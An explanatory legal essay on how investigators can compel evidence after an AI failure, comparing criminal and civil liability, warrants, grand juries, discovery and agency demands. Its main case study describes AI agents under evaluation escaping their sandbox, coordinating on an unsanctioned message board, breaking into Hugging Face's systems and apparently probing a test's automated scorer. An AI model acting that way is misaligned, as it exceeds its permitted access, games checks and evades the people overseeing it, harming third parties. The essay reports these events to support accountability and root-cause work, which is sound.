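# Liability and the power to investigate an AI catastrophe: subpoenas, seizure of evidence and root-cause analysis

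## What an investigation of an AI failure must obtain, and who can demand it

Investigators of an AI failure try to establish what the system did, why it did it, and what allowed the harm to follow. The developer, the company that trained the model, holds most of the evidence, including logs of the model's actions, saved copies of the model, the tasks it practised on during training, and staff messages about it. People outside the company can see the damage and whatever the company publishes. To see more, they need the company's consent or a legal power to compel disclosure.

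Liability is one source of this power. It means being legally answerable for harm or wrongdoing, under either civil law (damages, penalties, court orders) or criminal law (conviction and punishment). Lawsuits and prosecutions provide legal means to obtain documents and testimony from an unwilling company. This is the basis for the claim that outsiders need liability to get the evidence, and that without liability the cause of a large AI failure may never be known.

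The claim combines points from people who were mostly arguing for something else. Slabe (2026) comes close to making it in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, which proposes a criminal offence for developers whose AI systems cause serious harm, with a defence for those who took reasonable precautions. He pictures a prosecution as a public trial of the company's safeguards, and writes that at present no criminal court could hear the evidence. But his aims are to condemn and to reform. He grants that better reporting rules may reveal more about what happened, and wants the criminal law to mark conduct as wrongful.

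The usual case for civil liability is about deterrence and has even less to do with evidence. Writers in Lawfare defended tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, by arguing that the threat of judgments and settlements pushes companies towards safer practice. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, on similar grounds. It says a company that must bear the full social cost of its activities will keep investing in precaution until further precaution costs more than it saves.

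Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony without relying on liability. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, they said that, as far as they knew, the only people who had examined the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face did so with the consent of OpenAI, whose models carried it out. The claim therefore combines two propositions, that outsiders need the power to compel evidence and that liability is the way to get it. Many people who accept the first would look for that power elsewhere.

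Liability works only if somebody brings a claim, and Hugging Face, as Slabe notes, did not sue but formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. A court can also reach a verdict without learning the cause. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the event alone without examining the underlying data. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, conceded in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that for certain harms no one could bring a suit or collect a judgment. An essay in Noema includes among these any catastrophe that disables the legal system.

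### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, which it ran as agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began getting out of that environment on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 that joined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a review that OpenAI invited from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, but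 the company did not connect the two events until 20 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. It also disclosed the events to the European Commission's AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* records.

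### Four layers of cause

Root-cause analysis traces a failure past its immediate trigger, such as agents escaping and breaking in, to the technical and organisational conditions that allowed it. For an AI system, those conditions lie in four layers: the model's behaviour, the training that produced it, the containment or monitoring that failed to stop it, and the management decisions behind the training and the safeguards.

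*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes a little differently, into system factors (such as training data and design), contextual factors (such as the task and the available tools) and cognitive errors (failures of the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or execution). It has no separate category for management, although the aviation scheme it cites as a model classifies organisational influences and poor supervision alongside crew errors. A discussion of legal powers has to treat management separately, because the evidence about it is of a different kind and a company has different reasons for withholding it.

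To establish how a model behaved, investigators need the run logs, which record each command and its result, and the transcripts, which for many models include a chain of thought, the model's written reasoning before it acts. The developer holds these, while a victim holds only the traces on its own machines. Those traces are not enough because, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains, a harmful action does not by itself show that a model was working against its developer's intentions. The model may have acted for benign reasons. After the Hugging Face attack, the company's forensic work reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions, and early accounts described an attempt to steal test answers. Wijk and colleagues, who had some 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the board, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be finding out how the test's automated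 scorer worked. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

**Training.** To find out why the model behaved as it did, an investigator needs the checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved during training), the training data, the training environments in which the model practised, and the scores used to reward some attempts over others. Almost nobody but the developer has these records. OpenAI's own account suggests that they are important. The model that drove most of the attack had been given training meant to make it more persistent and more collaborative with other agents. During training runs in May, agents that could not reach files they needed began leaving notes for one another, and some later found a way onto the internet. OpenAI states that agents in the July attack had trained during the same period. The overlap in dates suggests a connection but does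 not establish that training rewarded the conduct. An investigator would want to see the scores from those runs and compare checkpoints from before and after them.

METR proposes that investigators should be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's summary in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. More thorough work would remove parts of the training data to see how the resulting behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Even full access may not reveal the cause. Ezell and colleagues recall that when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only hypothesise that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had together caused the problem.

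**Containment and monitoring.** The relevant records are network settings, access records (which account used which credential, and when), monitoring alerts, and the notes of the staff who handled them. Cloud hosts, software suppliers and the victim each hold some of these records, which can easily be lost. After the attack, OpenAI reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected systems. This is ordinary security practice, but it erases whatever a machine held unless someone copies it first. OpenAI reports that it preserved the storage of one compromised service on 5 July and later moved the checkpoints concerned into restricted storage.

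**Management decisions.** Risk assessments, approvals, internal messages and staff testimony show who knew of a danger and what they did about it. OpenAI's chronology leaves some of this unclear. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Messages and interviews could show what happened to the May observation in between, but model transcripts will not. Prosecutors are interested in the same material. The law firm Jones Walker inferred from a subpoena to OpenAI in a separate criminal inquiry in Florida that the attorney general's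 office was looking for internal awareness of a risk and for design choices the company made in the face of it.

### The instruments of compulsion

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. But a developer can decline a request. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs of the incident. After OpenAI replied on 31 August, his office complained that the company had still not released the logs and had instead pointed to already public material. A letter from one member of Congress is not legally enforceable, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce.

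The mildest legal instrument is the preservation demand, a letter telling a company to keep material that may become evidence. It does not require the company to hand anything over, but it makes the preservation duty, an obligation not to delete or alter such material, hard to overlook. In US law, that duty generally begins once a company can reasonably foresee litigation, with or without a letter. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a request of this kind.

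An agency or attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena, which some statutes call a civil investigative demand, before any lawsuit. Alabama served one on OpenAI in August. The recipient gathers the documents itself, so the issuer depends on the recipient to search honestly and completely. A search warrant removes that dependence because a judge authorises officers to enter, search and seize, and they can take or copy the machines before anyone has sorted through them.

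In the US, a grand jury hears evidence in secret, can compel documents and testimony, and decides whether to indict. In practice, prosecutors choose what it asks for. The secrecy matters for root-cause analysis because the public may never see the record a grand jury collects, even if it is excellent.

Discovery is the stage of a US civil lawsuit in which each side can compel relevant evidence from the other, including sworn testimony. The English counterpart is disclosure. A lawsuit like the one California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November 2026 can lead to discovery. He alleges that the company's lack of transparency leaves the true extent of its violations unknown, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Regulatory inspection lets officials examine a company's records, premises or systems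 because the company belongs to a regulated industry, even if no one suspects it of wrongdoing.

In outline the US position is as follows, though the details vary by statute and by state.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What they must show first | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation demand | Anyone with a possible claim; investigating authorities | Nothing | The letter carries no penalty of its own. A court can later penalise a party that lost evidence it had a duty to keep, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime |
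| Investigative subpoena | An agency or attorney general with that power under a statute | That the inquiry falls within the statute and the material is relevant; some statutes also require reason to suspect a violation | The issuer asks a court to enforce the demand; defying the court's order is contempt |
| Search warrant | Police or prosecutors, through a judge | Probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime | Officers search anyway; obstructing them is an offence |
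| Grand jury subpoena | Prosecutors, in the grand jury's name | Very little; the recipient must persuade a judge that the demand is unreasonable | Contempt, with fines or, for individuals, jail |
| Discovery | The parties to a civil lawsuit | A cause of action (a legally recognised ground for suing) in a complaint that survives dismissal, then relevance and proportionality | A judge orders production, with penalties up to judgment against the party that refuses |
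| Regulatory inspection | A regulator with authority over the company | Usually only that the statute covers the company | Fines, a court order or a warrant, as the statute provides |

Legal privilege limits all of these instruments, because it protects communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, from compelled disclosure. OpenAI's report says the company retained outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Companies commonly arrange incident work this way, and the arrangement can support a claim that the experts' analysis is privileged. Privilege does not cover ordinary server logs, so an investigator may get the raw logs but not the best existing explanation of them.

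The legal instruments also don't reach all four layers equally well. They were developed to obtain documents and testimony, which suits management decisions and much of the monitoring record. Investigating the training layer requires the more unusual step of running experiments on an unreleased model, using the developer's own computers. US discovery rules allow a party to test or sample evidence as well as copy it, but a judge would have to weigh such a demand against its cost and the developer's trade secrets.

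There are four main positions on who should hold these powers. Supporters of liability hold that a credible lawsuit or prosecution provides the means to force evidence from an unwilling developer. Arnold and Llerena would give that power to a no-blame investigation, an official inquiry that aims at prevention and assigns no fault, on the model of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Those who favour standing regulatory powers would let a regulator routinely question and inspect developers, without waiting for a victim to sue or a prosecutor to suspect a crime. Defenders of voluntary inquiry expect a developer to show more, and sooner, to researchers it has invited than to opponents who may use the material against it.

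## The case for criminal liability: warrants, grand juries and seizure

In an ordinary business dispute, the other side often has its own copies of the important letters and can notice a gap in what a company hands over under a subpoena. After an AI failure, outsiders have little to compare with what the developer hands over, so a search warrant is more valuable than usual.

Warrants belong mainly to criminal law, although some regulators can enter premises under their own statutes. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *Human–Robot Interactions and Procedural Law*, describe the traditional rule that the state may use the intrusive measures of a criminal investigation only if it suspects that someone has committed a crime. Slabe writes that no criminal offence squarely fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, although a human who did the same things would have committed several. If he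 is right, a judge would have to refuse a warrant application after a similar event, because the search could not produce evidence of a crime. A new offence would then widen what investigators can seize, even if no prosecutor ever won a conviction under it. Slabe doesn't make this argument, but it is the best reason for someone who cares mainly about root causes to support his proposal.

### How US prosecutors obtain evidence

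Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a federal officer or prosecutor applies to a magistrate judge for a search warrant, normally with a sworn statement. The statement has to show probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. The warrant must also specify the place to search and the things to seize. At an AI developer, investigators might seize the logs of certain evaluation runs, the checkpoints of one model over a few months, and the messages of the teams in charge. They therefore need to know something about the company's systems before they arrive, which they could learn from a victim, a former employee or the company's own publications.

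Officers have at most 14 days to carry out the warrant, but Rule 41 lets them seize storage devices, or copy them on the spot, and search the contents later. Forensic examiners usually make an image, a complete copy of a device that can include deleted files if nothing has overwritten them. They also compute a hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered the data, so they can later show that the copy is faithful.

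This procedure developed around office computers. A large AI developer keeps its records on thousands of machines, many of them in rented data centres, so officers would have to copy selected storage or serve a warrant on the cloud host. A copied checkpoint is also of little use without the software and hardware to run it, and it is unclear how much technical help a court can order the company to give. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's phone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the matter after it found another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court decided how much technical work a company can be made to do for investigators.

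Prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas with much weaker suspicion than a warrant requires. The leading case is *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), in which companies that distributed sexually explicit material objected that prosecutors had not shown their records to be relevant. The Supreme Court held that a judge may uphold such an objection only if there is no reasonable possibility that the category of material will yield information relevant to the general subject of the investigation. The Court reasoned that a grand jury cannot show probable cause at the start, because its task is to find out whether probable cause exists. A grand jury may also investigate just to assure itself that nobody has broken the law.

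Investigators need a suspected crime to get a warrant. The requirement is looser for grand juries, but prosecutors must still be looking into a possible crime. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Procter & Gamble* (1958) that using a grand jury to gather evidence for a civil case would be an abuse. An inquiry aimed only at preventing the next accident would presumably meet the same objection.

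A grand jury can also compel testimony, which a search warrant cannot. An engineer who helped design a training run may be the only person who can explain why it rewarded some behaviour, but the Fifth Amendment lets that engineer refuse to give answers that could be incriminating. Prosecutors can then ask a judge for an immunity order under 18 U.S.C. 6002 and 6003. The order requires the witness to testify and bars the government from using the testimony, or anything learned from it, against that witness in a criminal case, except in a prosecution for perjury or a similar offence. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). A witness who still refuses can be jailed for contempt until the grand jury's term ends, for up to 18 months. Immunity can be worth granting for root-cause analysis, because it gets investigators an explanation in exchange for a lower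 chance of punishing one person.

Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court decided in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot refuse to produce records on the ground that they would incriminate it, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that the employee who keeps those records cannot refuse either, even if handing them over would incriminate the employee. A company can still claim legal privilege over communications with its lawyers, but a court can set that privilege aside if the company used the communications to further a crime or fraud.

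Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. Congress passed the provision in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had shredded documents. It also applies to someone who acts "in contemplation" of an investigation that has not yet begun. Because the offence requires intent to obstruct, a security team that wipes compromised servers to stop an attacker does not commit it, even if investigators lose evidence. Section 1519 covers any matter within the jurisdiction of a federal agency, including a civil or safety inquiry, so supporters of criminal liability can't count it as an advantage unique to their approach.

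### Whose guilty mind?

Most serious crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), which means intention, knowledge or, for some offences, recklessness. A corporation has no mind, so courts attribute a person's state of mind to it. US federal law holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit (*respondeat superior*). English law is narrower, according to Slabe, because the offender must be a senior manager who was using powers that came with the job. Both rules require a human offender. An AI agent is not an employee, and the law does not attribute a state of mind to it.

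Some US courts soften the rule by adding together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved an instruction telling jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. That approach could combine the knowledge of the OpenAI team that noticed an agent using a message board in May with that of the staff who advised in June that an evaluation did not need to stop. But other courts have been wary of it, and combined knowledge does not establish an intention to break into another company's computers.

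Prosecutors have occasionally tried to hold the makers of dangerous technology criminally liable for recklessness. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Both cases suggest that a conviction depends on proof that particular people foresaw a particular danger, but an AI developer can say, often truthfully, that it did not foresee what its model would do.

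Prosecution is harder still when a user commits the crime and the developer is accused of helping, because knowing that some customers are criminals and serving them anyway is generally not enough for a conviction. Just Security contrasts two cases. Staff of the website Backpage edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past moderation, and several of its officers were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as any other customer, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial.

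### Two ways to make the company answerable

Slabe proposes a new offence that would not require prosecutors to identify a guilty person. They would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a test inside the company would count. Prosecutors would not have to show that the AI system knew or intended anything. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, or materially assisting, such harm.

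The model is section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under it, a large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it more likely than not had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe places the burden of proof on the company because the company has the evidence. He cites two American precedents, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations that their employees had committed. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering.

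Mihailis Diamantis, a US law professor, would keep the existing offences and change the rule of attribution. In Slabe's account, he argues that if a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the firm's own, much as it treats an employee's. Courts would infer the firm's state of mind from patterns of injurious conduct. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove, and that the quality of the firm's safeguards would not affect its guilt.

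The two proposals differ considerably in what they require for a conviction, but less in what they require for a search. Under Slabe's offence, an investigator would need reason to believe that serious harm had occurred and that the company's system had caused it. The warrant application would not need to address the company's precautions, since officers do not normally have to disprove a defence before they search. Under Diamantis's rule, the investigator would need reason to believe that the system had done something the criminal law forbids, with enough purposeful behaviour to support an inference about state of mind. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed from its own machines might well be enough. The problem of proving a pattern would arise mainly at trial, when investigators would already have the logs.

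The harm threshold makes a larger difference. Slabe notes that the damage in the Hugging Face attack was contained, so the attack might fall below the threshold a legislature chose. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access a crime even if it causes little or no damage. Diamantis's rule could therefore allow investigation of a near miss that Slabe's offence would not cover, and investigators have most to gain from studying near misses before anything worse happens.

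The proposals also give prosecutors reasons to look for different evidence. A trial about reasonable precautions would concentrate on containment, monitoring and management, while one about the system's own conduct would concentrate on logs and transcripts. Neither would require anyone to establish why training produced the behaviour, although a thorough prosecutor might want to investigate it.

A reversed burden could draw out evidence without a search. It gives companies a reason to keep good records beforehand, because a defendant that cannot document its precautions will struggle to prove them. It also gives a company with a favourable account a reason to present it early, in the hope of avoiding a charge. British experience offers some support. When Rolls-Royce settled bribery allegations in 2017, including charges of failing to prevent bribery, it had given the Serious Fraud Office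 memoranda of its internal interviews and access to digital files that its lawyers had not first filtered for privilege. But the reversed burden was at most one of several pressures on the company, because the agency could already compel documents and answers, and Rolls-Royce was also trying to avoid prosecution for other offences.

It might not be enough by itself. The company would choose what to show, and evidence that its precautions were reasonable is only part of the evidence about what went wrong. A developer whose internal record was damning might also prefer to plead guilty and pay. The case would then end with a statement of facts negotiated between prosecutors and defence lawyers, and the public would see little else. Investigators would still need the warrant to learn anything from such a company.

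### When suspicion is enough

Critics can reply that an investigation does not require a provable offence. A warrant requires probable cause that evidence of a crime is in a certain place, and the owner need not be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's office for photographs of people who had attacked officers, although nobody accused the newspaper of anything.

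On this view, the Hugging Face attack looked at first like an ordinary crime. On 16 July the company disclosed that an unknown party had broken into its systems, which gave investigators sufficient reason to suspect a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Five days later OpenAI said publicly that its agents had done it during a test. An officer applying for a warrant after that would have had to tell the judge about OpenAI's explanation, but would not have had to accept it. A person might have directed the agents, or noticed the intrusion and let it continue, and investigators would have had good reason to seek the logs to find out.

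A judge cannot issue a warrant, however, if the conduct would not be a crime even on the worst facts investigators could plausibly find. When a developer's agents break out of a test, the worst plausible finding is usually that managers knew of the danger and carried on, which is recklessness. The computer-crime statute punishes intentional access, and whether it covers a reckless developer is contested. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) says existing law may give no clear-cut answer.

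Homicide law is easier to apply, because manslaughter and reckless homicide require recklessness or serious negligence, not intent to kill. The Ford prosecution shows that a state can bring such a charge over the design of a product. If an AI system killed people, prosecutors would have an offence to investigate from the first day. The gap that Slabe describes is thus widest for near misses and purely digital damage, and narrower for a catastrophe with many deaths.

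Fraud law can fill part of the gap, because a company that tells customers or investors its tests are secure, while its staff know otherwise, may be deceiving them for money. But the suspected offence limits what officers can take. A fraud warrant would cover evidence of what managers knew and what they told the public, though it would be difficult to extend to checkpoints and reward scores.

On 18 November 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies she did not name, over what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reported the announcement two days later. According to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, her office is investigating whether someone is violating existing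 state law on an ongoing basis. Mayes did not say which offence she had in mind. The announcement is good evidence that a prosecutor can open an inquiry into autonomous agents under present law, but it does not yet show that a judge would approve a search.

### Florida's inquiry into OpenAI

Florida's case began with a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, when a gunman killed two people. Records of the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT later became public. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that he had asked when the student union was busiest and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention. OpenAI said it had found the account after the shooting and given the information to police unprompted.

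Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a general investigation in April 2026, covering risks to children and national security as well as the shooting. OpenAI promised to cooperate, according to CBS News' *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors*. By early May, Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) explains that Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, who is as responsible as the person who commits it. It adds that Uthmeier's office has cited this rule as the possible basis for a charge.

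His subpoena covers March 2024 to April 2026. It asks for OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and for its policies on reporting possible crimes to the police. As Ramsden and Loring describe them, these demands concern management decisions and staff procedures. The documents could show what the company told its employees to do about a dangerous user, but an investigator would need the model itself and its training records to explain why it answered as it did.

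The legal theory has the same weakness that defeated the FedEx case, since ChatGPT presumably served the accused man as it serves everyone else. It would also be hard to apply to an event like the Hugging Face attack, because aiding and abetting requires a principal offender, and there is none when agents act without a human's instruction.

Uthmeier seems to want a firmer legal basis for prosecution. On 8 September he proposed legislation to create criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The investigation was still under way that day (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). He had also sued OpenAI in civil court on 1 June, and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) describes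 a further filing in that case, made in late September, to restrain the company's development work. Florida has thus been able to demand documents even though its theory of guilt is doubtful.

### The search of X's offices in Paris

French prosecutors have gone further and entered a company's premises. A French prosecutor directs the first stage of an investigation, with the police. For sufficiently serious offences, a judge can authorise a search without the occupant's consent. If the case is complex, the prosecutor can hand it to an investigating judge, who has to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt and can commission reports from technical experts. This is closer to a root-cause inquiry than the work of an American prosecutor, who builds one side of a case. But French law shares the problem of the guilty mind, because a company generally commits a crime only through its organs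 or representatives.

The Paris inquiry concerns the social network X and Grok, a chatbot built by xAI and available on X. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) reports that prosecutors opened the case on 12 January 2025 after two complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, one of them from a member of parliament. They used existing computer-crime offences, including falsifying the operation of a data-processing system. Later they added suspected complicity in distributing sexual images of children, denial of crimes against humanity, and the spreading of sexual deepfakes. They also collected a statistic that bears on cause. X replaced a child-protection tool with its own in 2025, and between June and October its reports of French cases to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material fell by 81.4%.

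Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office led the search, with the French police's cybercrime unit and Europol, the EU's police agency. Prosecutors called their approach constructive and said they aimed to make X comply with French law, according to Dnews' *Έλον Μασκ*. They summoned Elon Musk and the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino for voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came.

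In early May investigating judges took over, and prosecutors asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation, which is short of a charge in the American sense. If any of the five ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*. Musk has called the investigation politically motivated. By 28 August Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation, in a book due out the following week, according to Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*.

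The case is strong evidence that prosecutors can find an offence to investigate when AI is involved. They began with an old computer-crime law and two complaints about an algorithm, and police searched the building 13 months later. But the offences are mostly about illegal content, which people can see and a statute can define. The prosecutors have not published what the search recovered, so it's impossible to say whether it helped them understand why Grok behaved as it did.

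### Evidence in another country

X and xAI are American companies and are unlikely to keep a model's training records in a Paris sales or policy office. French officers can look at data held elsewhere if a computer in the office gives access to it, subject to international agreements when the data is abroad. They need help from American authorities to get anything more. In March the prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that they suspected someone had orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the companies' value, according to WTOP News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026). The Justice Department has reportedly declined to cooperate with the French investigation, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*.

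The US CLOUD Act of 2018 followed Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored in Ireland. It requires providers of communication and remote computing services under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. It also lets foreign governments that have an agreement with Washington send orders directly to American providers. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first to conclude such agreements. The Act covers data that a provider holds for or about its customers, which excludes a developer's own emails and training logs. US prosecutors rarely need the Act for those, because a grand jury subpoena already obliges a company within US jurisdiction to produce records it controls abroad. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 1983 in a case against the Swiss commodities firm Marc Rich.

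The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. Authorities in one member state can order a service provider's office or legal representative in another to produce electronic evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, even if the data is stored outside Europe. Providers that disobey face fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover. The Regulation covers subscriber details, traffic data and content from services through which users communicate or store data. A prosecutor could use it to find out who asked a chatbot for something illegal, if the chatbot counts as such a service. The Regulation gives no general power to demand the developer's safety assessments, reward scores or staff messages.

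However, a developer that rents computing power is itself a customer, and any checkpoints and logs it keeps on another company's cloud could count as customer content under either law. Prosecutors could then go to the host without warning the developer, which would help if they feared that someone would delete the records. But the Regulation directs orders to the organisation that controls the data unless approaching it might harm the investigation, and US Justice Department guidance from 2017 likewise directs prosecutors to go to the business customer first where they can.

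## The case for civil liability: agency subpoenas and court discovery

Prosecutors can use their powers over an AI developer only to investigate a possible crime. Civil law gives two other groups a way to get the same records. Government agencies can demand documents and testimony to find out whether a company has broken a civil statute, and people the company has injured can sue and use discovery. Neither group can normally send officers to seize the company's machines, so both depend on the company to search its own files.

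### Why an agency needs no probable cause

The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told some salt producers to report on their compliance with an order against them, though it had no evidence that they were violating it. Two companies refused, calling the demand a fishing expedition. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that it was one, and still upheld the demand.

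The justices reasoned that a court can call only for evidence relevant to a dispute already before it, while an agency has to find out whether there are grounds for one. An agency is therefore more like a grand jury, and it too may investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, or even out of "official curiosity". Its demand for information is lawful if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

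For AI, the condition about authority matters most, because an agency has only the investigative powers that a legislature gave it. The Supreme Court found the FTC's power to investigate in section 6 of the FTC Act, and said that section 5, which prohibits unfair methods of competition, confers no such power. In a later case, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a demand from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the bureau had not stated what conduct it was investigating, which its statute requires it to do. The court called an agency's authority to issue subpoenas "a creature of statute".

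### What the FTC can demand from a developer

The FTC's main tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand, which can require documents, physical things, written answers and oral testimony. The demand must state the conduct that may be a violation and the law that applies. The U.S. Code defines a violation here as an unfair or deceptive practice or a breach of antitrust law. According to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

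The words "likely to cause" let the FTC investigate near misses, which is useful for studying AI failures. But the word "consumers" means the FTC needs a theory that connects the event to consumers. When a developer's agents break out of a test and into another company's servers, for example, the FTC might suspect that the developer misled customers about its safeguards, or that weak containment put the public's data at risk.

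The demands that the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 fit that pattern. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). A lawyer needs marketing materials to prove deception, but an engineer looking for the cause of a breakout would have little use for them. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, an agency spokesperson described the subject as potential consumer-protection violations. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company.

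*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR. The statute lets the FTC send a demand to any person or organisation that may have relevant material, so the FTC could ask for whatever METR kept from its review of the Hugging Face attack.

A company that objects can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand. If it still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court. Investigations at this stage are generally not public. The company can then settle without admitting liability, in which case outsiders may learn only what the agency puts in its complaint.

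Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to answer specific questions in writing about their business, conduct, practices and management, even when it doesn't suspect a violation. The FTC can use the answers for a general study with no law-enforcement purpose, and can publish parts of what it learns if that serves the public interest. A company that still hasn't complied 30 days after a formal notice of default faces a penalty for each further day.

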